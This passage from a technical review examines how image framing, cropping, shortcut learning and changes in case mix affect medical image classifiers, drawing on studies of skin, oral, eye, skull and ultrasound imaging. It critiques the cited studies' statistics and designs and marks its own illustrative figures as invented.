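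The higher figure was misleading even for the two training hospitals. On Mount Sinai's images alone the AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's it was 0.733. Pooling the images raised it because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set but only about 20% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of roughly

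(0.92 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.86

The network could easily use this shortcut, since a similar network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to vary the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

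Some of the difference in rates came from labelling, which was looser at Mount Sinai than at the other two sites. Software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images in all 6,254 cases. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Trolleys and curtains visible in photographs could reveal the department just as easily. A developer who adds emergency photographs to a clinic training set therefore needs to check that each disease appears at similar rates in both groups.

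### A skin classifier in three emergency departments

The most direct test on emergency photographs comes from South Korea. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin. Every image came from an emergency department, whereas developers of photograph-based airway models have mostly left out emergency patients.

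Staff took the photographs with their own phones during care, in whatever light was available and at no set distance. The team collected 6,000 images from 4,815 patients at two hospitals for development, using 5,400 for training and 600 for internal validation, with no patient's images in both sets. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard design from 2015, already trained on everyday photographs. The team used no augmentation, so any variety in the training images came from the original photographs.

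The external test used 100 images from 100 patients at a third hospital. The classifier's accuracy was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.99). A classifier that always answered "urticaria" would have scored 0.64.

| Diagnosis | Images | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urticaria | 64 | 63 | 1 classified as cellulitis |
| Herpes zoster | 20 | 18 | 1 classified as urticaria, 1 as cellulitis |
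| Cellulitis | 16 | 15 | 1 classified as urticaria |

Accuracy on the 600 internal images was 0.98, so the classifier lost very little accuracy at a new hospital. This is good evidence that even a fairly old and simple classifier can work well on emergency photographs.

The result is much weaker evidence of how a classifier would perform after moving from a clinic to an emergency department, because both training and testing used emergency photographs (the A(i, i) case in the notation used earlier for poses). The case mix was also very similar, with urticaria, shingles and cellulitis accounting for 62%, 21% and 17% of the development patients and 64%, 20% and 16% of the external ones. The main differences were the hospital, its staff and their phones.

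The investigators also filtered the photographs, keeping only those with the lesion in the centre and clearly in focus. This removed 7 of the 107 external images. If all seven had stayed in and the classifier had got every one wrong, its accuracy would have been

96 ÷ 107 ≈ 0.90

with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.94. The true figure for the 107 would probably be higher. The team excluded images for poor quality, for not showing the lesion adequately, and for lack of a confirmed diagnosis. Only the first two reasons concern photography, and without a confirmed diagnosis nobody can mark an answer right or wrong. If three of the seven had lacked a diagnosis, for example, the lower bound would be 96 of 104, or 0.92.

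The filter alone therefore cannot make this a bad result. But it could still hide a large weakness on the worst photographs, since a classifier that failed on all seven would be useless for that group.

A more important limitation is that a person did the cropping. Someone displayed each photograph on the hospital's image viewer and captured a square of 224 by 224 pixels containing the lesion. The classifier received that square without any resizing. This step did much of the work of automated cropping, with a human in place of the detector, so the 0.96 includes no detector failures. If a detector produced good crops for 90% of such photographs, and the classifier were right on 60% of the bad crops, the earlier formula would give

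0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.60 ≈ 0.92

Both of those percentages are invented, because nobody has tested a detector on these images.

Even careful manual crops left some distractions in the picture. Lee and colleagues produced heat maps for the four errors. In three of them, the strongest activation was mostly outside the lesion: on background skin, on a toenail and the edge of the image, and on clothing. They suggest testing whether preprocessing that focuses on the lesion would help. But a heat map cannot establish why a classifier made a mistake, and they published only a few representative maps of correct answers, so it is unclear how often the classifier relied on the background when it was right.

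Low confidence identified only some of the classifier's errors. If staff had reviewed every image with a top probability below 0.80, they would have checked six images and caught two of the four mistakes. The classifier labelled one photograph of shingles as urticaria with a recorded probability of 1.00, so no threshold would have caught that mistake.

The test was also easy. Working from the images alone, emergency specialists scored 95% to 99% and residents 90% to 97%, which suggests that most photographs were clear and the cases fairly typical. Three physician assistant nurses scored 73% to 75%. When the nurses saw the same images 15 days later with the classifier's answers, they scored 97%, although some of that gain could reflect memory or practice. The study provides little evidence on whether staff would follow a wrong answer, because they had already classified the four problem images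 correctly on their own, with one exception.

Real emergency patients also have drug rashes, contact dermatitis and blood clots that resemble cellulitis. The classifier would assign all of these to one of its three categories. If 30 of every 100 patients had some other condition and the accuracy on the remaining 70 stayed at 0.96, overall accuracy could be no higher than

0.70 × 0.96 ≈ 0.67

Better photographs or crops would not raise that limit. Lee and colleagues themselves advise against using the classifier as a stand-alone triage tool.

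### Photographs that doctors accept

The Sydney study gives a rough idea of how many ordinary emergency photographs would pass the Korean filter. Dermatology registrars (specialists in training) judged 94.6% of its skin photographs acceptable. The photographs were of 92 consecutive patients whom hospital staff had referred for advice, so nobody had chosen the best cases. At first sight, the 5.4% that the registrars rejected matches the 6.5% of external images that the Korean team excluded.

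The registrars' other answers make the match less convincing. Smith reports that they saw room for improvement in clarity for 54.3% of patients, in lighting for 39.1%, in colour accuracy for 12% and in the centring of the lesion for 10.9%. Between 54% and 65% of patients therefore had photographs that could have been clearer, better centred or both. A strict filter for sharp, centred images could easily remove far more than 5%, although a photograph with room for improvement isn't necessarily out of focus.

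"Acceptable" here meant good enough for a registrar to advise on a referral, which is a lower standard than good enough for a diagnosis from the picture alone. The registrars were confident in their diagnosis for 73.9% of patients, so for at least a fifth of patients they accepted the photographs without being confident in the diagnosis. They would have liked more photographs for 69.6% of patients. Their confidence was significantly associated with clarity and lighting, two of the properties that affected classifiers in the experiments with altered images.

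This evidence doesn't show how well a classifier would perform, because the Sydney team didn't run one and a confident registrar can still be wrong. A classifier may well be less tolerant than a doctor, since Young and colleagues' classifier gave inconsistent predictions on repeat photographs that often looked nearly identical. But a doctor's standard for photographs can also be stricter than a classifier needs. For example, Walter's team recommends including anatomical landmarks to help a dermatologist work out where on the body a rash is, but a classifier trained on close crops can't use them because cropping removes them.

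Researchers could answer this question fairly easily by running a classifier on all the photographs, comparing its predictions with the final diagnoses, and reporting accuracy separately for photographs that the registrars rejected, accepted with reservations, or accepted without reservations. Getting permission might be harder than the analysis. In the survey of emergency staff at the same hospital, Walter and colleagues found that 45.6% documented verbal consent for photography and only 1% obtained written consent.

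### Textbook images and local photographs

Another approach is to test one classifier on images from two kinds of source. *Automated Differentiation of Oral Red‐White Lesions* (Koochaki, Mousavie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that combines three networks to sort photographs of the mouth into five categories: normal tissue, leukoplakia and erythroplakia (white and red patches that can become cancerous), lichen planus (a chronic inflammation) and candidiasis (a yeast infection).

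Accuracy was 94.0% on images from medical atlases and public repositories, and 89.5% on photographs from the team's own clinic. The direction is what one would expect, because atlas editors choose sharp, well-lit examples. But there were only 24 images in the first group and 39 in the second. The standard error of the difference is about

√(0.940 × 0.060 ÷ 24 + 0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.07

so the 4.5-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +18 points. The data are compatible with a large penalty for clinic photographs, no penalty, or a modest advantage.

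The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of images either. The results for the separate diagnoses imply 57 correct answers out of 63. If 35 of the correct answers were for clinic photographs and 22 were for images from other sources, the two accuracies would be 89.7% and 91.7%, a trivial gap of 2 points. If just one of those correct answers moved from the first group to the second, the accuracies would be 87.2% and 95.8%, a worrying gap of nearly 9 points. The published confidence interval for overall accuracy, 89.1% to 93.3%, is also much too narrow for 63 images. An ordinary calculation gives about 81% to 96%.

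The source of the images was also correlated with diagnosis. Atlases and repositories supplied 95 of the 128 erythroplakia images, while images of normal tissue and lichen planus came from the clinic. The two test groups therefore probably contained different diseases, and some diseases were harder to identify than others. The system identified 12 of 13 erythroplakias, compared with 10 of 12 cases of lichen planus. The network could also have learned a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study, by associating the look of atlas pictures with erythroplakia.

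Koochaki and colleagues also describe their test set inconsistently. They write that they used all atlas images only for training, but their results by source include atlas images in the test set.

The team removed clinic photographs with motion blur, poor lighting or low resolution, along with any on which its three experts disagreed, and cropped the rest by hand. The remaining images therefore do not represent unfiltered practice well. A comparison that could detect a 5-point gap would need far more images, with the same diagnoses in both groups and the blurred pictures left in.

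### From the clinic to users' own phones

A commercial skin application showed a much larger gap between professional and amateur photographs. In *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment*, Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025) studied SkinScreener, which rates a skin lesion as low, medium or high risk. An earlier study had tested it in a professional setting. The new study, from the Medical University of Graz in Austria, used 1,428 photographs that users had taken with their own phones. For the main results, the team counted both medium and high risk as suspicious.

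| | Professional setting | Users' phones |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of lesions | Dermatologists chose them, mostly in patients at high risk of skin cancer | Users chose them; the team took a random sample and applied exclusions |
| Checking the answer | Included a six-month check of atypical moles that doctors had left in place | Majority opinion of three dermatologists who viewed the photographs |
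| Sensitivity | 96.4% | 76.9% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 80.9% |

The published figures imply that the dermatologists considered about 307 of the lesions suspicious. The application rated 71 of these as low risk. About 214 of its 450 warnings, or nearly half, were for lesions the dermatologists did not consider suspicious.

Kränke and colleagues suggest image quality as one explanation, since the users' photographs more often had artefacts or were overexposed. That is plausible, but the first two rows of the table changed too. Some of the loss may come from the reference standard. When the senior dermatologist looked again at the 71 apparent misses, he agreed with the application on 22. Counting those lesions as harmless would raise sensitivity to

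236 ÷ (236 + 49) ≈ 83%

and close about 6 of the 19.5 points between the two tests. The correction is probably too generous. The dermatologist knew the application's answers, and he reviewed only disagreements, so the exercise could find errors that had counted against the application but none that had counted in its favour.

The users' photographs were less standardised than clinic pictures, but the study excluded many of the most difficult ones. It excluded lesions that were out of focus, partly under clothing, surrounded by hair, in a skin fold, or close to an eye, ear, nose, mouth or nail. It also excluded sunburned or broken skin and the two darkest skin types on a standard six-point scale. A manual review removed 139 of 1,567 sampled images for such reasons. Many emergency patients would meet at least one of these exclusion criteria, so the 76.9% figure may be too high for them.

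The paper concludes that people without medical training can use such applications reliably. That is hard to accept when the application missed nearly a quarter of the suspicious lesions, or 17% even after the generous correction. One author, Efferl, worked for the manufacturer during the study, and another, Kränke, joined it afterwards.

The team expects that automatically magnifying uploaded photographs, a form of automated cropping, would improve accuracy. The study did not test this, and magnification wouldn't correct overexposure.

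### Unfamiliar diseases

Differences in the mix of skin conditions may explain more of these losses than photography does. Rikhye et al. (2024) studied why classifiers of clinical skin photographs lose accuracy in new settings, and they point to these differences rather than to demographics or image capture.

An older test on photographs that patients took themselves supports this in part. In *Performance of a deep neural network in teledermatology* (2020), a classifier with 174 disease categories gave the correct diagnosis as its first choice in 41.2% of cases, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists and 49.3% for general practitioners. On the diagnoses it had been trained to recognise, the classifier scored 47.6% and the dermatologists 49.7%. The gap between them shrank from 19 points to 2 when the unfamiliar diseases were excluded, although the two comparisons don't match exactly because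 the second gives each diagnosis equal weight.

The classifier's performance in that study was also associated with image quality. The findings are compatible with the experiments on repeat photographs, since a classifier can give different answers to two pictures of the same mole and still make most of its errors on diseases that were missing from its training data. In an emergency department, even an excellent cropping system might therefore not reduce the largest source of error.

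### PanDerm and mixed images

PanDerm, a foundation model for dermatology, is a newer design than the networks in the Korean and Iranian studies. Its developers reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that non-dermatologists' diagnoses from clinical photographs improved by 16.5% when they used the model.

Anriot and colleagues (2026) gave it a harder test in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. It had to choose one of nine diagnoses for each of 1,117 cases, which deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. For comparison, 652 physicians each assessed sets of 100 cases from the same collection.

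| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient information | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

Each case included at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscopic image and a patient history. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the collection preserved the variation in image quality found in routine practice. However, the pictures were taken for specialist assessment of skin lesions, with a dermoscope available, so they are quite different from photographs taken in a hurry in an emergency department.

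The images-only version of PanDerm used only dermoscopic images, which vary less than ordinary photographs. Adding ordinary photographs and patient information lowered its accuracy by about 6 points, although a doctor would normally expect extra information to help. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Anriot and colleagues attributed part of the decline to distribution shift, because the clinical photographs were more complex than the ones in PanDerm's training data.

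This result is consistent with non-standard photographs harming even a modern model, but it doesn't establish that they do, because the photographs and the patient information were added together and either could have caused the decline. Running the same model with only the photographs added, and then with only the patient information, would separate the two effects. Repeating the photograph-only run with cropped images would show how much of any loss came from framing.

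## Direct comparisons of cropped and uncropped images

Running a classifier on full frames and on crops of the same images is the most direct way to measure the effect of cropping. Several teams have done this, mostly with scans instead of photographs. Their results seem to conflict, with large gains in some studies and almost none in others. The studies also differ in design. Some teams trained separate classifiers on full frames and crops, while others tested both on the same classifier.

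### Retrained and fixed classifiers

This table shows invented AUCs for two hypothetical classifiers, one trained on full frames and the other on crops of the same photographs. Each classifier is tested on both full frames and crops.

| Trained on | Tested on full frames | Tested on crops |
|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Crops | 0.70 | 0.86 |

In the notation used earlier for poses, a team that retrains the classifier for each kind of image measures

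A(crop, crop) − A(full, full) = 0.86 − 0.80 = +0.06

This is the right comparison for developers who are building a new system and have to decide whether it should crop. A hospital that already owns a classifier needs to know what happens when the classifier stays fixed and only the test images change. If its classifier learned from full frames, the effect of cropping is

A(full, crop) − A(full, full) = 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08

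Adding a cropper would make this classifier less accurate, even though a new system would do better with one. If the hospital's classifier learned from crops, the effect is

A(crop, crop) − A(crop, full) = 0.86 − 0.70 = +0.16

A classifier trained on a specialist clinic's photographs may behave like one trained on crops, even if nobody cropped the images, because the photographer stood at the right distance and centred the eyes or the lesion. A photograph of a patient on a trolley, with a small, off-centre face, differs from those training images, and cropping might make it more like them. Only an experiment that keeps the classifier fixed can test whether cropping improves an existing model's results in this way.

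### Level crops of misaligned eyes

Wu and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to tilted heads. They built a detector on YOLOv8, an object detection network, and trained it on 5,400 photographs of 600 inpatients with strabismus to draw a rotated box around both eyes. They tested it on 432 photographs of 48 outpatients, 36 of whom they photographed with phones, and on 500 pictures from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of faces.

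The table gives the detector's results. Precision is the share of its boxes that were correct, and recall is the share of eye regions it found. The inpatient figures come from five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the images into five parts and, for each part, train a model on the other four and test it on that one.

| Test images | Precision | Recall | AP50 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
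| Inpatients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.893 |
| Outpatients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.801 |
| Public faces | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.792 |

The detector found essentially every pair of eyes, including some partly covered by fingers or cotton swabs. The lower scores in the last column mean that its boxes matched the experts' less closely on new groups of people. Specialists took an average of 6.5 minutes to crop and upload nine photographs of one patient, while the detector processed nine in about a quarter of a second.

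To test whether better crops improved diagnosis, the team started with 1,000 photographs of people looking straight ahead and cropped them in three ways. It trained and tested a strabismus classifier on each set of crops, again with five-fold cross-validation.

| Cropper | Levels the eyes | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | No | 0.856 (0.837–0.875) | 0.834 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
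| Faster R-CNN | No | 0.884 (0.866–0.902) | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.896 |
| Rotated box | Yes | 0.917 (0.901–0.933) | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The ranking is the same on every measure, but the numbers contain at least one mistake. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it should lie between them, but in all three rows it is higher than both. The AUCs could still be right, since they don't depend on those columns.

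Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to levelling, which is plausible given the distortion described earlier, but the croppers also differed in other ways. Dlib locates 68 landmarks across the whole face and can fail if a mask or a finger hides some of them, whereas Faster R-CNN detects the eye region directly and draws an upright box. Neither levels the eyes, yet their AUCs differ by 0.028, nearly as much as the 0.033 between Faster R-CNN and the rotated box. Differences other than levelling could therefore explain the 0.033 as well. A cleaner experiment would use the rotated-box detector throughout and compare results with and without levelling.

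There may also have been little tilt to correct. The article gives the tilt of the detector's training photographs as −12.6 to 5.7 radians, with a median of 0. The unit must be wrong, because 12.6 radians is two full turns. Two example photographs have tilts of 0.457° and 2.382°, which suggests that the range is in degrees and that no head in the training set tilted by more than about 13°. For the strip of eyes in the earlier example, a tilt of 2.4° changes the width-to-height ratio of the upright box from 4:1 to only 3.5:1, and a tilt of 13° changes it to 2.2:1. A patient whose head has rolled onto one shoulder could easily be at 40°. The 1,000 photographs in the classification test may have been more tilted than the training photographs, but the article gives no figures for them.

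The statistical evidence is moderate. A test comparing the rotated box with Faster R-CNN across the five folds gave a P value of 0.046. Any two of the five classifiers shared three-quarters of their training photographs, so their results were not independent and the true P value is probably higher.

More importantly, the team retrained the classifier for each cropper and never trained or tested one on full frames. The experiment ranks three ways of cropping, and a developer could reasonably use it to choose a rotated box over an upright one. It cannot show how much cropping improves performance over the original photographs, because the AUC of a full-frame classifier is unknown and could have been 0.80 or 0.92. It also doesn't show whether level crops would help a strabismus classifier that a hospital already uses.

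### How much an imprecise crop costs

The strabismus detector was so reliable that the experiment shows little about what happens when detection goes wrong. *An Artificial Intelligence System for Staging the Spheno‐Occipital Synchondrosis* (Halimi Milani, Mills and colleagues, 2025), a study of skull scans, shows more. The study classified a growth plate at the base of the skull into five stages, from completely open (stage 1) to completely vanished (stage 5). The plate gradually closes as a young person matures, so orthodontists can use it to judge how much growth remains.

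The images were single slices from three-dimensional dental CT scans. A person rotated each slice about 45 degrees to level the growth plate, then cut out a rectangle twice as wide as it was high. The team compared several networks on these manual crops. It then used YOLOv11, a later model in the same family as the strabismus detector, to crop the region automatically, and ran its best classifier on the new crops. The team calls this classifier "pre-trained", which suggests they did not retrain it on the automatic crops.

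Accuracy on the scans was 88.9% with manual crops and 82.5% with automatic ones. The choice of crop mattered more than some choices of network, since an 18-layer ResNet, a much simpler design, reached 84.9% with manual crops, more than the best network achieved with automatic ones.

AP50 was 0.728 for detecting growth plates, far below the 0.995 for eyes. An eye has strong edges and a familiar shape, while a closing growth plate is a faint line in bone. Among skin lesions, a dark mole could likewise be easier to detect than a pale rash.

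The crop-error formula from the earlier section gives a rough idea of how many bad crops could explain the loss. With an accuracy of 0.889 on good crops, and an assumed accuracy of 0.55 on bad ones, the share of bad crops would be

(0.889 − 0.825) ÷ (0.889 − 0.55) ≈ 19%

If the classifier did no better on bad crops than random guessing among five stages, the share would be about 9%. The true share is unknown because AP50 does not convert directly into a share of usable crops.

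Besides imprecise positioning, a missing rotation step may explain some of the 6.5-point drop. The team describes the automatic version as detection, cropping and classification, with no step that levels the growth plate. If the automatic crops were not levelled, the classifier received growth plates at different angles and with more surrounding bone than in its training images. For example, an upright box around a 2:1 rectangle tilted by 45 degrees is a square, and the rectangle fills only 44% of it.

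The loss was uneven across the stages. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Stage | Manual crops | Automatic crops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, open | 92.2 | 89.4 | −2.8 |
| 2, upper edge closed | 79.1 | 73.2 | −5.9 |
| 3, half closed | 81.8 | 74.6 | −7.3 |
| 4, closed with a visible scar | 83.0 | 68.5 | −14.5 |
| 5, vanished | 95.7 | 90.8 | −4.9 |

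Halimi Milani and colleagues suggest that automatic cropping improved the model's focus at stages 3 and 5, but the scores fell at every stage. They fell most at stage 4, where the only visible trace is a thin scar that a poorly placed or badly angled crop could easily cut off or obscure. A faint rash or a slightly drooping eyelid might be just as vulnerable.

The scans were also easier than emergency photographs. A chin rest held each patient's head in a standard position, and the team had removed 477 of the original 1,200 scans, mostly because the growth plate was between stages. Imperfect cropping therefore lowered the classifier's score by 6.5 points even on clear cases with almost no variation in pose.

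### When full frames work almost as well

Automatic cropping caused no such loss in a much larger study of ovarian tumours. In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025) collected 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. They trained 19 classifiers to separate benign from malignant tumours, each time leaving out a different centre and testing on it. Sensitivity was 84.9% and specificity 87.3%, both higher than the averages for the 33 expert examiners who assessed the same cases.

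Four trainee gynaecologists cropped every image by hand so that the tumour was central and filled most of the picture. Christiansen and colleagues trained classifiers on these crops and also tested them on the uncropped images. This is the fixed design, and it resembles using a trained classifier on a badly framed photograph in a clinic. They report "only a marginal decrease" in performance, which surprised them because the training data contained no uncropped images. They suggest that cropping may not be necessary. The classifiers did as well on crops made by a detector as on the manual crops.

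These classifiers hardly needed cropping, so small errors in the crop made little difference. A badly placed box can seriously harm performance only if the classifier depends on a well-placed one. The growth-plate classifier was trained on level rectangles of one fixed shape and may have depended on them much more.

Several features of the ovarian study could have made the classifiers tolerant of uncropped images. Each training image went through five random distortions and a small random crop, so the tumour was not always in the same place. The classifiers averaged their scores over all of a patient's images, typically four, which reduces the effect of one bad image. The team had also excluded 4.8% of cases for poor image quality, including cases where the tumour was blurred or only partly visible.

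The most important difference from emergency photography is probably that an "uncropped" ultrasound image is already well framed. The examiner holds the probe against the body, finds the tumour and adjusts the depth until it fills a good part of the screen. If the tumour spans a third of the image, it is still about 75 pixels wide after the software shrinks the image to 224 pixels. The skin lesion in the earlier example, which spanned a tenth of the photograph, was only 22 pixels wide. The ovarian result suggests that a robust classifier can work without a tight crop, but it is much weaker evidence for lesions that almost disappear when the image is shrunk.

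### When cropping helps a great deal

Studies of the heart suggest the opposite. *Cardiac phase detection in echocardiography using convolutional neural networks* (Farhad, Masud and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks on cropped and uncropped frames from ultrasound videos. The networks had to recognise the moments when the heart's main pumping chamber is fullest and emptiest, and each was apparently retrained for each kind of image. The table gives the AUC of the team's own network, DeepPhase.

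| Task | Uncropped | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Fullest against in-between frames | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Emptiest against in-between frames | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All three kinds of frame | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The article's text gives slightly different numbers, with 0.84 instead of 0.85 in the first row. Across eight networks and three tasks, all 24 AUCs were higher with cropping, by between 0.03 and 0.25. Every comparison used frames from the same 100 videos, so together they are weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be. With 100 frames in each class, the standard error of an AUC near 0.7 is about 0.04, so the smallest gains could be chance, but a gain of 0.15 is less likely to be.

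Farhad and colleagues averaged the coordinates of experts' outlines of the chamber over all the images and cropped to the resulting window, rather than using a detector. Judging by the formulas, they used the same window for every frame. This works only because heart scans of this type all show the chamber in roughly the same place. In a set of emergency photographs, the same window would contain an eye in some pictures and only background in others.

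The crop probably helped mainly by removing irrelevant pixels, not by preserving detail. The original frames were only 112 pixels square, so a network lost little detail by taking in the whole frame. Each network trained on frames from only about 60 videos, and Turgeman and Tirer's calculation predicts that discarding irrelevant information helps most when training examples are few.

The earlier finding by Elyasi and colleagues that framing accounts for much of the difference between collections of heart ultrasound images is consistent with this. Their networks outlined the chamber instead of classifying the image. The Dice score measures how well an outline matches an expert's:

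Dice = 2 × area of overlap ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The team trained a network on one collection of images and tested it on another, preparing the images in three ways. The first only resized each image, the second also added padding, and the third was the full method of masking, cropping and padding described earlier.

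| Trained on | Tested on | No preparation | Padding only | Masking, cropping and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC-QU | EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.777 |
| HMC-QU | CAMUS | 0.243 | 0.284 | 0.631 |
| Unity | CAMUS | 0.599 | 0.704 | 0.812 |
| CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.545 | 0.485 | 0.514 |

Padding keeps the heart's shape correct but leaves the scan at whatever size and position it had in the original image. On its own, padding produced about a tenth of the total gain in the second row and half in the third. The apparent lack of gain in the first row is doubtful because the HMC-QU network's scores on four of the six collections are identical to four decimal places with and without padding. Retraining on padded images would almost certainly have changed the scores slightly, so the team may have reused the earlier results.

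Cropping did not always help. The full preparation improved results for 19 of the 25 combinations of different training and test collections, left one unchanged and worsened five, none by more than 0.03.

The largest gains again went to a network with very little training data. The network trained on HMC-QU's 288 images gained an average of 0.31 across the other five collections, while the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic's 14,930 images gained 0.04. Gains didn't closely follow training set size, since the CAMUS network had 1,600 training images and gained only 0.05. Still, training set size could reasonably explain why the heart and ovarian studies differed. A classifier trained on thousands of varied images may learn to ignore the background, and so need software to remove it less than one trained on a few hundred.

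These heart experiments are still weak evidence about whether cropping can restore an existing classifier's accuracy. Both teams appear to have retrained their networks for each way of preparing the images, so the networks could adapt. Drawing an outline also depends more directly on position than identifying a disease does, because the network has to label every pixel correctly.

### Shortcuts that survive a crop

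A classifier that scores higher after cropping may be relying on some other feature that the crop left in, rather than on signs of disease. Elyasi and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could still recognise which of six collections a heart image came from after masking, cropping and resizing. Its average accuracy across the collections was 97%, compared with 17% for guessing. Adjusting brightness and contrast barely changed this, and the team attributes the remaining differences between collections mainly to texture, fine detail and shape. If one collection contained more sick patients than another, a classifier could use those differences as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia network did with the two hospital systems.

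In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the same risk in photographs. They trained networks to recognise plus disease in images of premature babies' retinas. In this condition, the blood vessels at the back of the eye become wide and twisted, and the baby may need urgent treatment to prevent blindness. Software found the black border around each image, cropped it away with a margin of 10 pixels, and resized the rest.

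Kian Ara and colleagues write that cropping reduced the variation due to the border, but that they ran no experiment to check for shortcuts. The classifier could still have used illumination, focus, camera angle or the amount of retina in view. They also did not test uncropped images, so the effect of the crop on accuracy is unknown.

The warning matters because the 98 images on which the same paper's best network had an AUC of 0.929 came from only eight babies, three of whom had plus disease. Anything the photographs of those three babies had in common, such as dimmer light or a different angle, could have raised the score. When the team left out one baby at a time, the AUC ranged from 0.838 to 0.989.

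The labels are another reason for suspicion. A doctor had diagnosed each baby from a full set of images, and every image in the set received the same label, whether or not it showed the abnormal vessels. The team showed two ophthalmologists 30 single images, 18 of them with the plus label. One graded 14 of those 18 as healthy, and the other graded 17 as healthy. If specialists usually cannot see the disease in a single image, a network that assigns the right label must be using something they missed or discounted. That could be a subtle change in the vessels or the way the operator photographed a sick baby. This is only a hint, because the 30 images were not the same set as the 98 in the network's test.

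### Training on uncropped photographs

Some developers skip cropping and train the classifier on whole photographs. This approach needs no detector, which could fail, and nobody has to draw boxes on thousands of training images. The surrounding skin also remains available for comparison. Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues (2026), in *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity*, give the work of preparing images as their reason. Earlier systems for scoring eczema relied on cropped lesions or on outlines that experts drew pixel by pixel, which makes those systems hard to use on a large scale.

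The team collected 3,676 phone photographs of 1,016 adults with atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, at 16 Japanese institutions. Dermatologists scored each photograph from 0 to 3 for redness, swelling or small bumps, scratch marks, and thickened skin. A single network learned to predict all four scores. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four signs.

| What the network had to recognise | AUC |
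|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | 0.778–0.832 |
| Score of 2 or more | 0.825–0.860 |
| Score of 3 | 0.901–0.959 |

These results show that a network can learn a useful amount from uncropped, unmasked photographs taken in varying light and from different angles. Given these results, a developer might reasonably ask whether a cropper is worth the effort. However, the predictions were far from reliable for individual patients. When the software gave scratch marks a score of 2 or more, it was right only 26% of the time, partly because such scores were uncommon. Yamanaka and colleagues, all employees of Pfizer or the medical information company M3, present the software as a training aid for doctors, not as a tool for clinical decisions.

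"Uncropped" again does not mean badly framed. A doctor chose a representative patch of eczema and held the phone about 10 cm from the skin. Every photograph came from the same model of iPhone and included a colour scale. A typical phone camera covers an area about 13 cm wide at that distance and about 130 cm wide from a metre away. A patch of eczema 5 cm across would therefore span

5 ÷ 13 × 224 ≈ 86 pixels

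of the network's input in the study's photographs, but only about 9 pixels in a picture taken from a metre away. By moving in close, the doctor had done most of a cropper's work before pressing the button.

The study did not include a cropped version for comparison. Cropping might have raised the AUCs by removing clothes and background, or lowered them by removing normal skin that helps the network judge redness. Because the lesion takes up so much of the frame, either effect could well be small, as it was for the ovarian images.

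### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the seven studies in this section. The two that appear to have kept a classifier fixed while changing the crop used CT slices and ultrasound images. The three that used photographs did not compare crops with full frames. None of the seven therefore measured how much accuracy a trained classifier for photographs regains when software crops a badly framed picture, which is what an emergency department would most want to know.

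| Study | Images | Classifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Photographs of eyes | Retrained for each cropper | AUC 0.917 with level crops, 0.884 and 0.856 with two croppers that do not level; no full frames |
| Halimi Milani and colleagues | CT slices of the skull (not photographs) | Apparently fixed | Accuracy 88.9% with manual crops, 82.5% with automatic ones |
| Christiansen and colleagues | Ultrasound of the ovaries (not photographs) | Fixed, trained on crops | Marginal loss on uncropped images; automatic crops as good as manual ones |
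| Farhad and colleagues | Ultrasound of the heart (not photographs) | Apparently retrained | AUC up from 0.70 to 0.85 on one task |
| Elyasi and colleagues | Ultrasound of the heart (not photographs) | Outlining network, apparently retrained | Dice up from 0.243 to 0.631 for one pair of collections; 5 of 25 pairs slightly worse |
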